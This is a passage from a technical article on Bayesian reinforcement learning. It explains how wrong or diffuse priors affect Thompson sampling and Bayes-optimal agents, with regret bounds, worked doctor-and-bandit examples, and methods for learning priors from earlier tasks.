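| Tree search over beliefs | 6.43 | 0.51 | 35.6 | 33.9 |
| Formula chosen by simulation | 7.03 | 1.09 | 42.5 | 39.3 |

The tree search, by Guez, Silver and Dayan, approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as its computing time grows. The algorithm in the last row tries many simple decision formulas on problems simulated from its prior and keeps the best one.

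With the wrong prior, these four learning algorithms scored 5% to 8% lower on the chain and at least 84% lower on the grid, where Kolter and Ng's algorithm did barely better than random. The size of the problem probably explains much of the difference. In the grid, a move either succeeds or leaves the agent where it is, but under the inaccurate prior all 25 cells are equally likely destinations. After 25 successful moves in one direction from one cell, the agent still predicts success with a probability of only 26/50. It has to learn the success rate separately for every cell and direction, while discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

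Random exploration also helped more when the prior was wrong. On the grid, the greedy algorithm did best with no random actions when its prior was accurate, and with 20% random actions when its prior was wrong.

The strength of a wrong prior also matters. On a five-state chain problem from earlier papers, Kolter and Ng's algorithm did well with weak priors but worse with a strong uniform one. Its exploration bonus treats prior counts as real observations. With β = 2.5, the value that worked best in their tests, the first bonus is 2.5 under a nearly empty prior but only 0.096 under a prior worth 25 observations. So a strong wrong prior gives the agent a poor model and removes most of its incentive to test that model.

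The sooner an algorithm stops exploring, the more it relies on its prior. In *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013) designed an algorithm greedier than Kolter and Ng's. It outperformed the algorithms it was compared with when the prior was not seriously misleading, but did worse than they did when the prior was badly misspecified. Kawaguchi and Araya-López attribute this weakness to the algorithm's greediness.

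Kawaguchi and Sato (2013), in *Prior-Free Exploration Bonus for and beyond Near Bayes-Optimal Behavior*, proposed a bonus meant to combine the advantages of both approaches. The algorithm comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy when the prior is not greatly misspecified. If the prior is utterly wrong, it falls back on PAC-MDP behaviour, provided an existing PAC-MDP algorithm can handle the problem. This protects the agent from being permanently misled, but the agent must then do the heavy exploration that PAC-MDP algorithms require.

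### Should a Bayesian care?

A committed Bayesian can object to judging a policy by how well it does in one fixed environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and its prior already specifies how much each one should count. It accepts less reward in environments it considers very unlikely in order to get more in the likely ones. Bubeck and Liu describe the Bayesian problem as well defined and "merely" computational, in contrast to Robbins's view that a strategy must have low regret in every environment.

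The PAC-MDP standard also has drawbacks. Kawaguchi notes that algorithms that satisfy it often explore so much that they collect little reward for a long time, and that experimenters tend to tune them until the guarantee no longer holds. An agent with a short life may never make up the reward it lost while exploring.

The objection is sound if the prior accurately describes how likely the environments are. A designer who chose the prior mainly for convenience can still use it to calculate how much expected reward they would give up for protection. In the discounted one-try example at *p* = 0.09, Thompson sampling's expected reward is about 0.002 lower than the Bayes-optimal policy's, but it earns 2.49 more if the arm is good. A designer who thinks *p* might be 0.10 instead of 0.09 has good reason to use Thompson sampling.

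## How much reward is lost when the prior is slightly or badly wrong?

In the one-try example with ten undiscounted rounds, an agent with a prior of 0.09 that the unknown arm is good never tries it and collects 5. If one in ten such arms is actually good, trying the arm would have earned 5.05 on average. The small error stops the agent from trying the arm, but lowers its average reward by only 0.05, or about 1%.

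A Bayes-optimal agent loses little reward when its prior is slightly wrong, because it switches from one policy to another only where the two are about equally good under that prior. If the prior is nearly right, the two policies are also about equally good on average in reality.

### A bound for the Bayes-optimal policy

Let *P* be the true distribution of environments, *P*′ the agent's prior, and *D* the total variation distance between them. Each reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for *H* steps, so a policy's expected total reward in any one environment is between 0 and *H*. Replacing *P*′ with *P* moves probability *D* from some environments to others, which changes the policy's average total reward across environments by at most *HD*.

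We can apply this twice. Write V(π, P) for the average reward of policy π when environments come from *P*. Let π* be the best policy for *P*, and let π′ be the agent's policy, which is the best one for *P*′. Then

V(π*, P) ≤ V(π*, P′) + HD ≤ V(π′, P′) + HD ≤ V(π′, P) + 2HD

The middle step holds because no policy does better than π′ under *P*′. The agent therefore loses at most 2*HD* on average. In the one-try example, *D* is 0.01, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual loss is 0.05.

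The argument also covers an agent that can't plan exactly. If its policy is within δ of the best one under its own prior, it loses at most 2*HD* + δ.

No better bound holds for every problem. For example, suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. It earns 1 on every step behind one door and nothing behind the other. If the left door is the good one with probability 0.51, but the agent's prior puts that probability just under 0.50, the agent goes right and earns 0.49*H* on average instead of 0.51*H*. It loses 0.02*H*, which is 2*HD*.

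The actual loss is usually smaller than the bound. For the doctor with two patients left, the distance between the uniform prior and Beta(1, 2) is 1/4, so the bound is one recovery. If new treatments come from Beta(1, 2) and the doctor assumes a uniform distribution, the actual loss is 0.233 recoveries. The opposite mistake loses 0.008 recoveries.

### A weaker bound for Thompson sampling

The double application above fails for Thompson sampling, because Thompson sampling doesn't maximise expected reward under its prior. Simchowitz and colleagues instead compared its behaviour under two priors step by step. Let *B* be the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of the best and worst arms. They proved that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior *P*′ collects at most

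2H² · D · B

less than Thompson sampling with the right prior *P*, again on average over environments drawn from *P*. The comparison is with correctly informed Thompson sampling, which may itself be far from the best policy.

The proof first bounds how often the two versions choose different actions. After the same history, their action probabilities differ by no more than the distance between their posteriors. But two posteriors can be much further apart than the priors they came from. For example, suppose both priors give 0.998 to model C, but one gives the remaining 0.002 to model A and the other gives it to model B. The priors are 0.002 apart. If an observation rules out only C, the posteriors are 1 apart, the maximum.

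However, if the first prior is correct, such an observation occurs with probability only 0.002, so the average distance after the data is still 0.002. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that this average is at most 2*D*, however much data the agent has seen. The two versions can therefore be made to follow the same history except with probability at most 2*D* at each step, or 2*HD* in all. Once their histories differ, their rewards can differ by up to *B* on each of *H* steps, so the expected difference in total reward is at most 2*H*²*DB*.

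The table shows both bounds for *D* = 0.001 and *B* = 1.

| Steps | Maximum reward | Bayes-optimal policy, loss at most | Thompson sampling, loss at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

For horizons of 500 steps or more, the bound for Thompson sampling is at least as large as the maximum reward, so it is uninformative. The bound for the Bayes-optimal policy is 0.2% of the maximum at any horizon.

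A distance of 0.001 is also hard to achieve. Two normal priors with the same standard deviation are already 0.004 apart if their means differ by a hundredth of that standard deviation. With 100 independent arms, each with an error of that size, the distance is 0.04. Neither bound depends directly on the number of arms, but the distance can grow with more arms because the prior can be wrong about each one.

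Both bounds are also pessimistic over long horizons, because they don't account for data correcting the prior. Suppose no set of environments is more than twice as likely in reality as under the agent's prior. Then the agent's average regret is at most twice its Bayesian regret under that prior, by the same reasoning as for a grain of truth. A doctor who assumes a uniform distribution when the truth is Beta(1, 2) meets this condition. After a million patients, Bubeck and Liu's bound limits this doctor's regret to about 40,000 recoveries, while 2*HD* is 500,000.

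### Which algorithms are stable, and why that can mislead

Simchowitz and colleagues proved their result for a wider class of algorithms that includes Thompson sampling. They call an algorithm *n*-Monte Carlo if, after any history, changing the prior changes its action probabilities by at most *n* times the distance between the two posteriors. Thompson sampling has *n* = 1. Any algorithm that chooses its action based on *n* draws from the posterior is *n*-Monte Carlo, because changing the prior can change the action only if it changes at least one draw. The bound for the class is 2*nH*²*DB*. The proof extends to problems with several states, including states that the agent can't observe directly, because it doesn't rely on the structure of bandits.

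Looking ahead makes *n* large. One of their algorithms simulates the next reward of each arm and estimates how much that reward would help with the following choice. In an experiment with 20 arms and ten draws at each of the two stages of the simulation, their formula gives *n* = 20 × 10 × 23 = 4,600. With ten steps and *B* = 1, the bound is informative only if the priors are less than about 0.00001 apart. But when given the right prior, this algorithm did much better in the experiment than every version of Thompson sampling. Four of the arms revealed which task the agent was facing but never gave much reward. Thompson sampling never tried them because none of them was the best arm in any task.

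The exact Bayes-optimal policy isn't *n*-Monte Carlo for any *n*, because in the one-try example an arbitrarily small change in the prior around 1/11 can change the probability of trying the arm from 0 to 1. Its guarantee is still stronger than the one for *n*-Monte Carlo policies, so stable behaviour does not imply a small loss.

Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed a problem in which Thompson sampling loses about *H*²*D*/2, so their bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. They describe the construction as "rather contrived". One of a very large number of ordinary arms gives a reward of almost 1, and the others give almost nothing. One extra arm gives exactly 1 with probability *D*. Otherwise it gives very little, but the agent can tell from the exact amount which ordinary arm is the good one.

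With the right prior, Thompson sampling tries the extra arm with probability *D* on each step, because that is the probability that the arm is best. The extra arm usually isn't the best, but trying it reveals where the good arm is, and the agent then earns almost 1 on every remaining step. The wrong prior rules out the extra arm being best, so the agent never tries it and guesses among the ordinary arms. With *H* = 100 and *D* = 0.001, the agent earns about 4.8 less reward with the wrong prior than with the right one.

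But even with the correct prior, Thompson sampling collects only about 5 out of 100 here. A Bayes-optimal agent would try the extra arm first under either prior, because the information it reveals is so valuable, and would then collect nearly 99. So the extra factor of *H* in this example arises because Thompson sampling doesn't plan to gather information and has to discover it by luck.

### Why these bounds do not help in one fixed environment

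Both bounds concern averages over many environments, so the loss in a single environment can be much larger. In the one-try example, the average loss of 0.05 combines a loss of 5 when the arm is good with a gain of 0.5 when it is bad.

If there is only one environment, the true distribution puts all its weight there, so its distance from the agent's prior is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the prior probability of the true environment. With *p* = 0.09, the distance is 0.91 and 2*HD* is 1.82*H*, more than the agent could lose. The bound for the Bayes-optimal policy is informative only if *p* is above 1/2. For Thompson sampling over 100 steps, *p* would have to be above 0.995. A continuous prior gives the true environment probability zero, so the distance is 1 and both bounds are useless.

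### Two models and a small prior weight

For a single environment, the most precise results on the prior's influence come from Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*. They studied two arms and two models, each of which specifies the reward distributions of both arms. If the true model has prior probability *p*, the fixed-environment regret of Thompson sampling over *T* steps is at most of order

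- √(T/p) in general, which matters most when *p* is small
- √((1 − p)T) when *p* is close to 1

The proof requires that no reward be more than *s* times as likely under one model as under the other, for some constant *s*, so that one observation can't change the posterior too much. Liu and Li also found problems in which regret is at least of these orders.

For example, suppose the old treatment works for 55% of patients, and the doctor thinks the new one works for either 60% or 50%. It actually works for 60%, but the doctor gives that a prior probability of 0.01. Thompson sampling uses the new treatment only when it draws the 60% model, so at first about one patient in a hundred gets it.

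A rough argument explains the √(*T*/*p*) loss. As long as the posterior stays near *p*, the agent tries the informative arm about *pT* times in *T* steps. Detecting a difference of size Δ takes about 1/Δ² tries, so the worst case is a Δ of about 1/√(*pT*), which is just too small to detect. The agent then loses Δ on most of the *T* steps, for a total of about √(*T*/*p*). With *p* = 0.01 and *T* = 10,000, the agent tries the arm about 100 times and can miss differences of up to about 0.1.

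When *p* is close to 1, the agent chooses the wrong arm only about (1 − *p*)*T* times. The worst Δ is then 1/√((1 − *p*)*T*), and the total reward lost is about √((1 − *p*)*T*).

The full proof uses a property of Bayes' rule. If the data come from the true model, 1/(posterior probability of the true model) is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. For the doctor it starts at 1/0.01 = 100. A recovery on the new treatment lowers it to 83.5 and a failure raises it to 124.75. Since 60% of patients recover, the expected value after one patient is 0.6 × 83.5 + 0.4 × 124.75 = 100.

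The posterior probability of the truth is therefore unlikely to fall very far. The chance that it ever drops from *p* to a lower level *b* is at most *b*/*p*. For instance, if a doctor initially assigns the truth a probability of 1/2, the chance that this probability ever drops to 0.01 is at most 2%.

Liu and Li follow the posterior until it has risen by half or fallen to a low threshold. They choose the threshold so that the expected regret before that moment and the expected regret from a fall are both of order √(*T*/*p*). If the posterior has risen, the argument starts again from 1.5*p*, and the next contribution to the regret is √(2/3) times as large. The contributions form a geometric series, so their sum is still of order √(*T*/*p*).

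In this example, 1/(posterior) is also the average number of patients until Thompson sampling next uses the new treatment. Without a time limit, the expected wait therefore stays at 100 patients, no matter how many times the doctor has already used the new treatment. In most runs, the doctor soon becomes convinced that the new treatment is better, and the wait becomes very short. The average stays at 100 because a few runs with bad early results have extremely long waits.

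Ignoring constants, these results give a worst-case regret of about 100 over 10,000 steps when the prior is 1/2 for each model. When the prior is 0.99 for one model, the worst-case regret is about 10 if that model is right and about 1,000 if it is wrong. On these figures, the confident prior gives lower average regret only if the favoured model is right more than about 91% of the time.

The constants are too far apart for exact predictions. The upper bound for small *p* is 1,490*s*√(*T*/*p*), while the lower bound is about √(*T*/*p*)/238. But the order √(*T*/*p*) improves on the bound obtained by simply dividing Bayesian regret by *p*. With *p* = 0.01, the prior multiplies regret by 10 instead of 100. Liu and Li conjecture that the same improvement is possible for more than two models.

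This dependence on *p* also arises outside Bayesian methods. Liu and Li show that the standard bound for EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that gives each model a starting weight, depends on that weight in almost the same way. They suspect that no algorithm can do better with two models.

A small *p* is much less harmful when the models are related. If the doctor spreads a prior evenly over 1,000 possible success rates, the true rate has a weight of only 0.001. But 45% of the weight is on rates above 0.55, and the new treatment is the better choice under all of them. Liu and Li's lower bounds assume that the designer can't rely on such structure.

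### Priors that were meant to be neutral

A designer who knows nothing about the problem may choose a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to favour no particular answer. For rewards of 0 or 1, several such priors work equally well in the long run. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, found that such priors do not all work equally well when rewards are normally distributed and the agent knows neither their mean nor their variance σ².

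The priors in the table differ in how strongly they favour small variances. Two of them, the Jeffreys prior and the reference prior, are standard in statistics. The Jeffreys prior comes from applying a rule to the reward model that gives the same result however the parameters are written. The reference prior is designed to let the data influence the posterior as much as possible. The table gives each prior's density over the mean and variance, and the regret of Thompson sampling with that prior.

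| Prior | Density proportional to | Long-run regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over the variance | 1 | Lowest possible |
| Uniform over the standard deviation | 1/σ | Lowest possible |
| Reference | 1/σ² | Misses the lowest possible rate |
| Jeffreys | 1/σ³ | Grows at least as fast as a power of *T* |

The lowest possible regret grows as log *T* times a constant that depends on the arms. Under the Jeffreys prior, regret eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of this minimum. Honda and Takemura proved the two negative results for just two arms, one of which the agent knows completely.

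Suppose, for example, that the better arm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent knows that the other arm has mean −1. The first two rewards from the better arm are −1.50 and −1.52. Because these are so close together, and the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to small variances, the agent becomes almost certain that the arm's mean is near −1.51. Each round, the probability that it draws a mean above −1 for this arm is about 1 in 10,400, so on average it plays the worse arm for about 10,400 rounds before it tries the better one again.

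Only about one run in 5,400 starts with two rewards at least this close together and at least this low on average. But halving the gap between the two rewards makes the wait four times as long and the coincidence only half as likely. Over *T* rounds, a gap of about 1/√*T* has a probability of order 1/√*T* and makes the agent wait for of order *T* rounds, so it adds about √*T* to the expected regret. Starting with four tries instead of two reduces this to about *T*^(1/4), which is still far more than log *T*.

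The Jeffreys and reference priors are unsuitable when the goal is high expected reward. Honda and Takemura do not reject them outright, because most runs go well, and a designer who wants good performance with high probability might accept the risk of a bad run.

The uniform prior isn't a safe default either. Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, point out that its performance depends on how the designer writes the model. A prior that is uniform over σ achieves the lowest possible regret, but one that is uniform over 1/σ, which is the Jeffreys prior in another form, doesn't. They found similar differences for rewards spread evenly between two unknown limits.

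They remedy this by setting a lower limit on the estimated standard deviation and reducing that limit as the agent collects more data. With this change, Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret under both the Jeffreys and the reference prior, for normally and uniformly distributed rewards. In the example above, a lower limit of 1/*n* after *n* rewards would raise the estimated standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.5 and cut the average wait from about 10,400 rounds to 7.

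Strictly speaking, the agent no longer samples from its posterior. The effect of the lower limit also depends on the units of reward. If the true standard deviation is 0.001, a limit of 1/*n* exaggerates the uncertainty until the agent has tried the arm 1,000 times. This exaggeration doesn't affect the long-run rate but could matter over a short horizon.

### The cost of a wide prior

If too narrow a posterior is dangerous, a designer might prefer to start with a very wide prior. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, calculated what this costs Thompson sampling when each action is a list of *d* numbers. The expected reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. The prior over the coefficients is normal, and the rewards have normal noise with standard deviation σ. Apart from logarithmic factors, Bayesian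 regret over *T* steps is at most of order

σd√T + dr√v

where *r* is the greatest length of an action and *v* is the sum of the prior variances of the coefficients. The width of the prior appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow with *T*. In an earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür, the width multiplied √*T*.

Suppose *d* = 10, σ = *r* = 1, *v* = 100 and *T* = 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, while the earlier one is about 10,000. If the prior is ten times as wide (*v* = 10,000), the new bound rises to 2,000 and the earlier one to about 100,000.

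The width matters so little later on because one observation removes most of it. With a single coefficient, an action of size 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, one observation reduces a prior standard deviation of 10 to 0.995 and a prior standard deviation of 100 to 1.000. Agents with these two priors are then almost equally uncertain. With *d* coefficients, the agent loses reward in this initial way in each of *d* directions. Zhu and colleagues prove this by splitting the agent's total uncertainty about its chosen actions into an initial part, which depends on the prior, and a remainder that grows as √*T*. Their lower bound indicates that no algorithm can avoid the initial loss.

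The theorem assumes that the coefficients come from the wide prior. If a designer widens the prior as a precaution, the true coefficients are less spread out than the prior implies. Suppose the agent's prior has twice the correct standard deviation for each of the *d* coefficients. The true density is then at most 2^*d* times the agent's prior density, so the average regret is at most 2^*d* times the bound above. That factor is 2 for one coefficient but 1,024 for ten, which makes the bound too large to be much use.

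## Can an agent learn its prior from earlier tasks?

A designer who widens the prior as a precaution still has to guess how wide to make it. If the agent has already faced many similar tasks, the designer can instead estimate the prior from the data those tasks produced. The news website from the first section can do this because it serves one new user after another, and so can a doctor who tests a series of new drugs.

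In the standard setting, each task's environment comes independently from the same unknown distribution *P*. The agent acts for *H* steps in one environment, then moves to the next. It sees only the rewards of its actions, not the environments themselves. Researchers call this kind of learning across tasks meta-learning.

### Explore first, then plug in an estimate

Simchowitz and colleagues analyse a simple method in which the agent explores during the first tasks, estimates *P* from the results, and uses the estimate as its prior in all later tasks.

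Suppose a doctor has given each of 600 new drugs to two patients. Both patients recovered with 100 of the drugs, one recovered with 200, and neither with 300. The overall recovery rate is 400/1,200 = 1/3. If every drug worked for exactly a third of patients, both patients would recover with only about 67 drugs, so the drugs must differ. For a Beta distribution, the mean and the probability that both patients recover are

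α/(α+β) and α(α+1) / ((α+β)(α+β+1))

Setting these to 1/3 and 1/6 gives α = 1 and β = 2. With only one patient per drug, the doctor could estimate the mean of the distribution but not its spread.

For *K* independent arms with Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the estimate is within total variation distance *D* of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of tasks of order

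K² · log(K/δ) / D²

Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many tasks. If rewards are normal and the arms may be correlated, the number of tasks needed grows as *K*⁴, because the agent has to estimate a correlation for every pair of arms.

Longer tasks require a more accurate prior. The bound on Thompson sampling's loss grows as *H*²*D*, so if tasks become twice as long, the distance *D* must fall to a quarter to keep the same guarantee, which requires sixteen times as many earlier tasks. The bound for the Bayes-optimal policy grows as *HD*, so the distance must only halve, which requires four times as many.

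The agent also loses reward while it explores. As a rough model, suppose it loses one unit of reward in each of *m*₀ exploration tasks, then 1/√*m*₀ units in each later task because of error in its estimate. The total loss over *m* tasks is about *m*₀ + *m*/√*m*₀. For 10,000 tasks, about 290 exploration tasks minimize the total loss, at about 880 units.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested the recipe on a bandit with six arms and ten steps per task. The arms formed two groups of three, and the mean rewards within each group had a correlation of 0.9. Thompson sampling with a wrong prior that treated the arms as independent with mean zero soon fell behind the agents that learned their priors. After 5,000 exploration tasks, the agent that estimated both means and correlations did about as well as one that knew the true prior. An agent that estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

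Correlations matter here because tasks are so short. Under the true prior, a first reward that is 1 higher than expected raises the estimate for that arm by 0.5 and the estimates for the other two arms in its group by 0.45. An agent that assumes the arms are independent learns nothing about the other two from that reward.

The learning curves in these experiments somewhat overstate how well an agent would perform, because each point shows the result for the number of exploration tasks that turned out best, which an agent would not know in advance.

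### Keep a distribution over priors

The agent in *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) starts with a meta-prior, a probability distribution over possible priors. At the start of each task, it draws one prior from this distribution and runs Thompson sampling with it until the task ends, without a separate exploration phase. It then multiplies each candidate prior's weight by the probability of the task's rewards under that prior, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

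For example, suppose the doctor thinks that the recovery rates of new drugs are drawn either from the uniform distribution or from Beta(1, 2), with probability 1/2 each. Two patients take the first drug and neither recovers. The probability of this was 1/3 under the uniform distribution and 1/2 under Beta(1, 2), so the weight of Beta(1, 2) rises to 0.6. If Beta(1, 2) is correct and each drug is given to two patients, the logarithm of the odds in its favour rises by about 0.087 per drug on average, so it takes about 53 drugs to reach odds of 99 to 1.

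With normal rewards, the agent can learn the prior mean of each arm in a similar way. Let σ₀² be the variance of an arm's mean reward across tasks and σ² the variance of the noise. A task in which the agent pulls the arm *n* times adds

n / (nσ₀² + σ²)

to the precision of its estimate, where precision is one over the variance. Suppose σ₀ = 0.1 and σ = 1, and the agent wants a standard error of 0.01, a tenth of σ₀. With one pull per task it needs 10,100 tasks, and with 20 pulls it needs 600. However many pulls it makes, it needs at least 100 tasks, because each task contains only one draw from the prior.

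An arm that the agent doesn't pull adds nothing to this estimate, so incomplete learning can also occur across tasks if the agent comes to believe an arm is usually bad and stops trying it. Drawing the prior at random reduces this risk, because the draws vary most where the agent is least certain. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) replaces the random draw with the mean of the agent's distribution over priors, so the agent explores only through Thompson sampling within each task.

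How much does it cost not to know the prior? The proof in *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) splits regret into a part for learning the prior and a part for learning each task's own environment. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with the length of the tasks, the two parts over *m* tasks are

√(mHK) and m√(HK)

An agent that knew the prior would still have the second part. The first is smaller by a factor of √*m*, so it adds about 10% after 100 tasks and 1% after 10,000. In simulations by Kveton and colleagues, their agent's regret was also comparable to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends the approach to finite-horizon Markov decision processes. After an initial period, its bound on the error of the estimated prior shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

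These results assume the agent has the right meta-prior. In the Gaussian case, Kveton and colleagues also assume that it knows σ₀ and that the arms are independent. The agent that levelled off in the six-arm experiment was essentially their agent, so more tasks don't help with a feature of the prior that the agent isn't trying to learn.

An agent with only one task can't learn its prior from earlier ones, but it can choose between several learners that make different assumptions. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* describes an agent that uses draws from its posterior to estimate each learner's regret so far and follows the learner with the lowest estimate. In experiments, an agent with a wrong prior recovered if at least one of the learners was well specified. But the theoretical guarantee requires the agent's own prior to be correct.

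### Sequence models with an implicit prior

An agent can also acquire a prior without anyone writing one down. A sequence model is usually a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Suppose a designer trains one on patient outcomes from many past drugs, whose recovery rates were drawn from Beta(1, 2). The best possible predictions for another drug from this distribution are a recovery probability of 1/3 for the first patient, then 1/2 for the second if the first recovered or 1/4 if not. A Bayesian with the prior Beta(1, 2) would make the same predictions, so a well-trained model behaves as if the training distribution were its prior.

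*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains that a model trained to predict an expert's actions, instead of observations, can act as a Thompson sampler. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (2023) learned to predict the best action in a task from the history so far. Sampling an action from its predictions approximates Thompson sampling, because the predicted probabilities approximate the posterior probability that each action is best.

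Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train the model to predict outcomes instead. Before each choice, the model generates every outcome the agent hasn't seen, for all actions and steps, one after another. The agent takes the action with the highest average across observed and generated outcomes, then discards the generated ones.

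The model has to generate a long sequence because a single predicted outcome doesn't show how much the agent could still learn. Compare a fair coin with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The next toss of either coin has a 1/2 chance of being heads. But long generated sequences for the fair coin are all about half heads, while each sequence for the other coin is either all heads or all tails. This variation between sequences makes a Thompson sampler explore. Cai and colleagues show that agents that generate only one outcome can have regret that grows linearly.

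Their main theorem converts prediction error into regret. Let *E* be the model's excess log loss, meaning how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones, added up over all *H* outcomes of one action. With *K* actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per step is at most

√(K log K / (2H)) + √(K·E / 2)

For ten actions and 1,000 steps, the first term is 0.107. An excess loss of 0.001 adds 0.071, and an excess loss of 0.01 adds 0.224. Keeping the bound small requires a very small excess loss per prediction, since a total of 0.001 over 1,000 predictions averages only a millionth each.

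If the outcomes of different actions are independent and the order of an action's outcomes doesn't matter, the theorem shows that a low error on complete past sequences implies a low average error on any history the agent produces. Errors therefore don't compound, even though the agent's choices determine which outcomes it sees.

The second term doesn't shrink as *H* grows, so the total loss can grow in proportion to *H*. For Thompson sampling with an explicit but wrong prior, *E* is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the wrong one, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign. The divergence is infinite if the wrong prior excludes something that can happen, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' contrived problem with the extra arm, so this bound is not always better than their *H*² bound.

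The term persists because a Thompson sampler that gives an action less than a 1/*H* probability of being best expects to try it less than once in the whole task. This is very useful if the prior is right. When an agent chooses among a website's 1,000 articles over 10,000 steps, and its model uses headlines to rule out all but 20 in this way, Cai and colleagues' bound on regret per step falls from 0.59 to 0.18. But if the model wrongly rules out the best article, the agent will probably never collect the data that would correct it.

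In a simulation with ten actions, each with two numerical features, the agent with a flexible neural network had almost as little regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. An agent whose network could represent only a single Beta prior for each action did worse, because the true prior was a mixture of Beta distributions, but it still did better than Thompson sampling with a uniform prior. On 1,000 actions not seen in training, the flexible model's uncertainty was nearly as accurate as the true prior's. These actions came from the same distribution as the training data, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do on a different kind of task. The theorem has the same restriction, since *E* measures error on tasks like those the agent will face.

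### Earlier data from a different environment

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the earlier data come from a different environment. For example, a farmer may have old yields from another plot. The agent receives a batch of old rewards for each arm but doesn't know the policy that collected them. It assumes each arm's mean reward has changed by less than some limit *L*.

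Their algorithm isn't Bayesian, but it also depends on how far earlier data can be trusted. It scores each arm by the highest mean reward that is plausible given both the new rewards and the old ones, after allowing the old mean to rise by *L*. An agent that simply adds old results to its prior counts implicitly sets *L* to zero.

In the simulations, four arms had mean rewards of 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35. The agent had 500 old rewards per arm, assumed *L* = 0.05 and acted for 100,000 steps. The researchers varied only the old mean of the best arm.

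| Old mean of the best arm | Old mean plus L | Guarantee | Regret in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Logarithmic, best constant | Logarithmic |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | Logarithmic, worse constant | Logarithmic |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | None | Linear |

In the middle row, the true change is 0.11, more than twice the limit, but the agent can still believe that the best arm is better than the second-best. Its regret stayed below that of the same algorithm without old data, because the old data on the other arms were useful. In the last row, the old data make the best arm look worse than 0.50 even after the allowance. The agent chose the second-best arm on almost every step, losing about 0.1 each time and close to 10,000 in total.

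Prevost and colleagues note that regret eventually becomes logarithmic again if the amount of old data is fixed. This can take an extremely long time because the evidence the algorithm requires to dismiss an arm grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the amount of misleading data roughly squares the number of steps needed.

The harm was much smaller when an earlier bandit algorithm had collected the old data over 2,000 steps. The arm that was best in the new environment looked poor in the old one, so the algorithm rarely tried it and collected little misleading data about it.

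Only underestimating the best arm can break the guarantee. If every arm was better in the old environment than in the new one, the agent can safely set *L* to zero. In general, though, it needs some limit on how much the arms have changed. Prevost and colleagues prove that no algorithm can benefit from the old data while keeping its regret low for every possible size of change.

### Changed distributions and unseen tasks

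A prior that was accurate for earlier tasks can prevent the agent from noticing that the tasks have changed. Suppose the doctor has learned the prior Beta(1, 2) from 600 drugs, and each new drug now has only two patients. A Bayes-optimal doctor, like the sceptical one in the first section, gives both patients the old treatment. If better chemistry shifts the distribution to Beta(2, 1), trying each new drug would yield an average of 1.35 recoveries per drug instead of 1.10. The doctor never discovers this because no patient takes the new drugs.

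A Thompson sampler would still give the new drug to the first patient about one time in five, so it would collect some evidence of the change. But it can be slow to respond if it assumes that all tasks come from one fixed distribution. For example, after 600 drugs from Beta(1, 2), the doctor who was choosing between that distribution and the uniform one would need about 550 drugs from the uniform distribution, with two patients each, to bring the odds back to even.

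A learned prior can rule out rare tasks even if the task distribution never changes. The 20-arm experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues had 16 possible tasks, twelve of which had a probability of 1/120 each. The agent estimated its prior by counting how often it had identified each task. After 100 exploration tasks, each rare task has at least a 43% chance of never having been counted. On average, at least five of the twelve therefore have a prior weight of zero, which later data cannot raise.

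This barely affects average reward, because those five tasks make up only about 4% of future ones. The designer can give every known task a small extra count so that none has zero weight, but this works only for tasks the designer has thought of. For a task that occurs once in 1,000 times, the agent needs about 3,000 earlier tasks to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once.

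## Does a prior over all computable environments protect the agent?

A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. This includes computable tasks that nobody has thought of, which a designer couldn't single out for extra weight. The agent's prior therefore contains a grain of truth whichever computable environment it faces.

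A prior can't give infinitely many environments the same weight, so it has to favour some of them, usually the simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment gets a weight of 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves the weight. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, motivates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. The preference for the simpler rule is called Occam's razor.

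The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice has little effect on an agent that only predicts, but it can greatly affect one that also acts.

### Why prediction is safe

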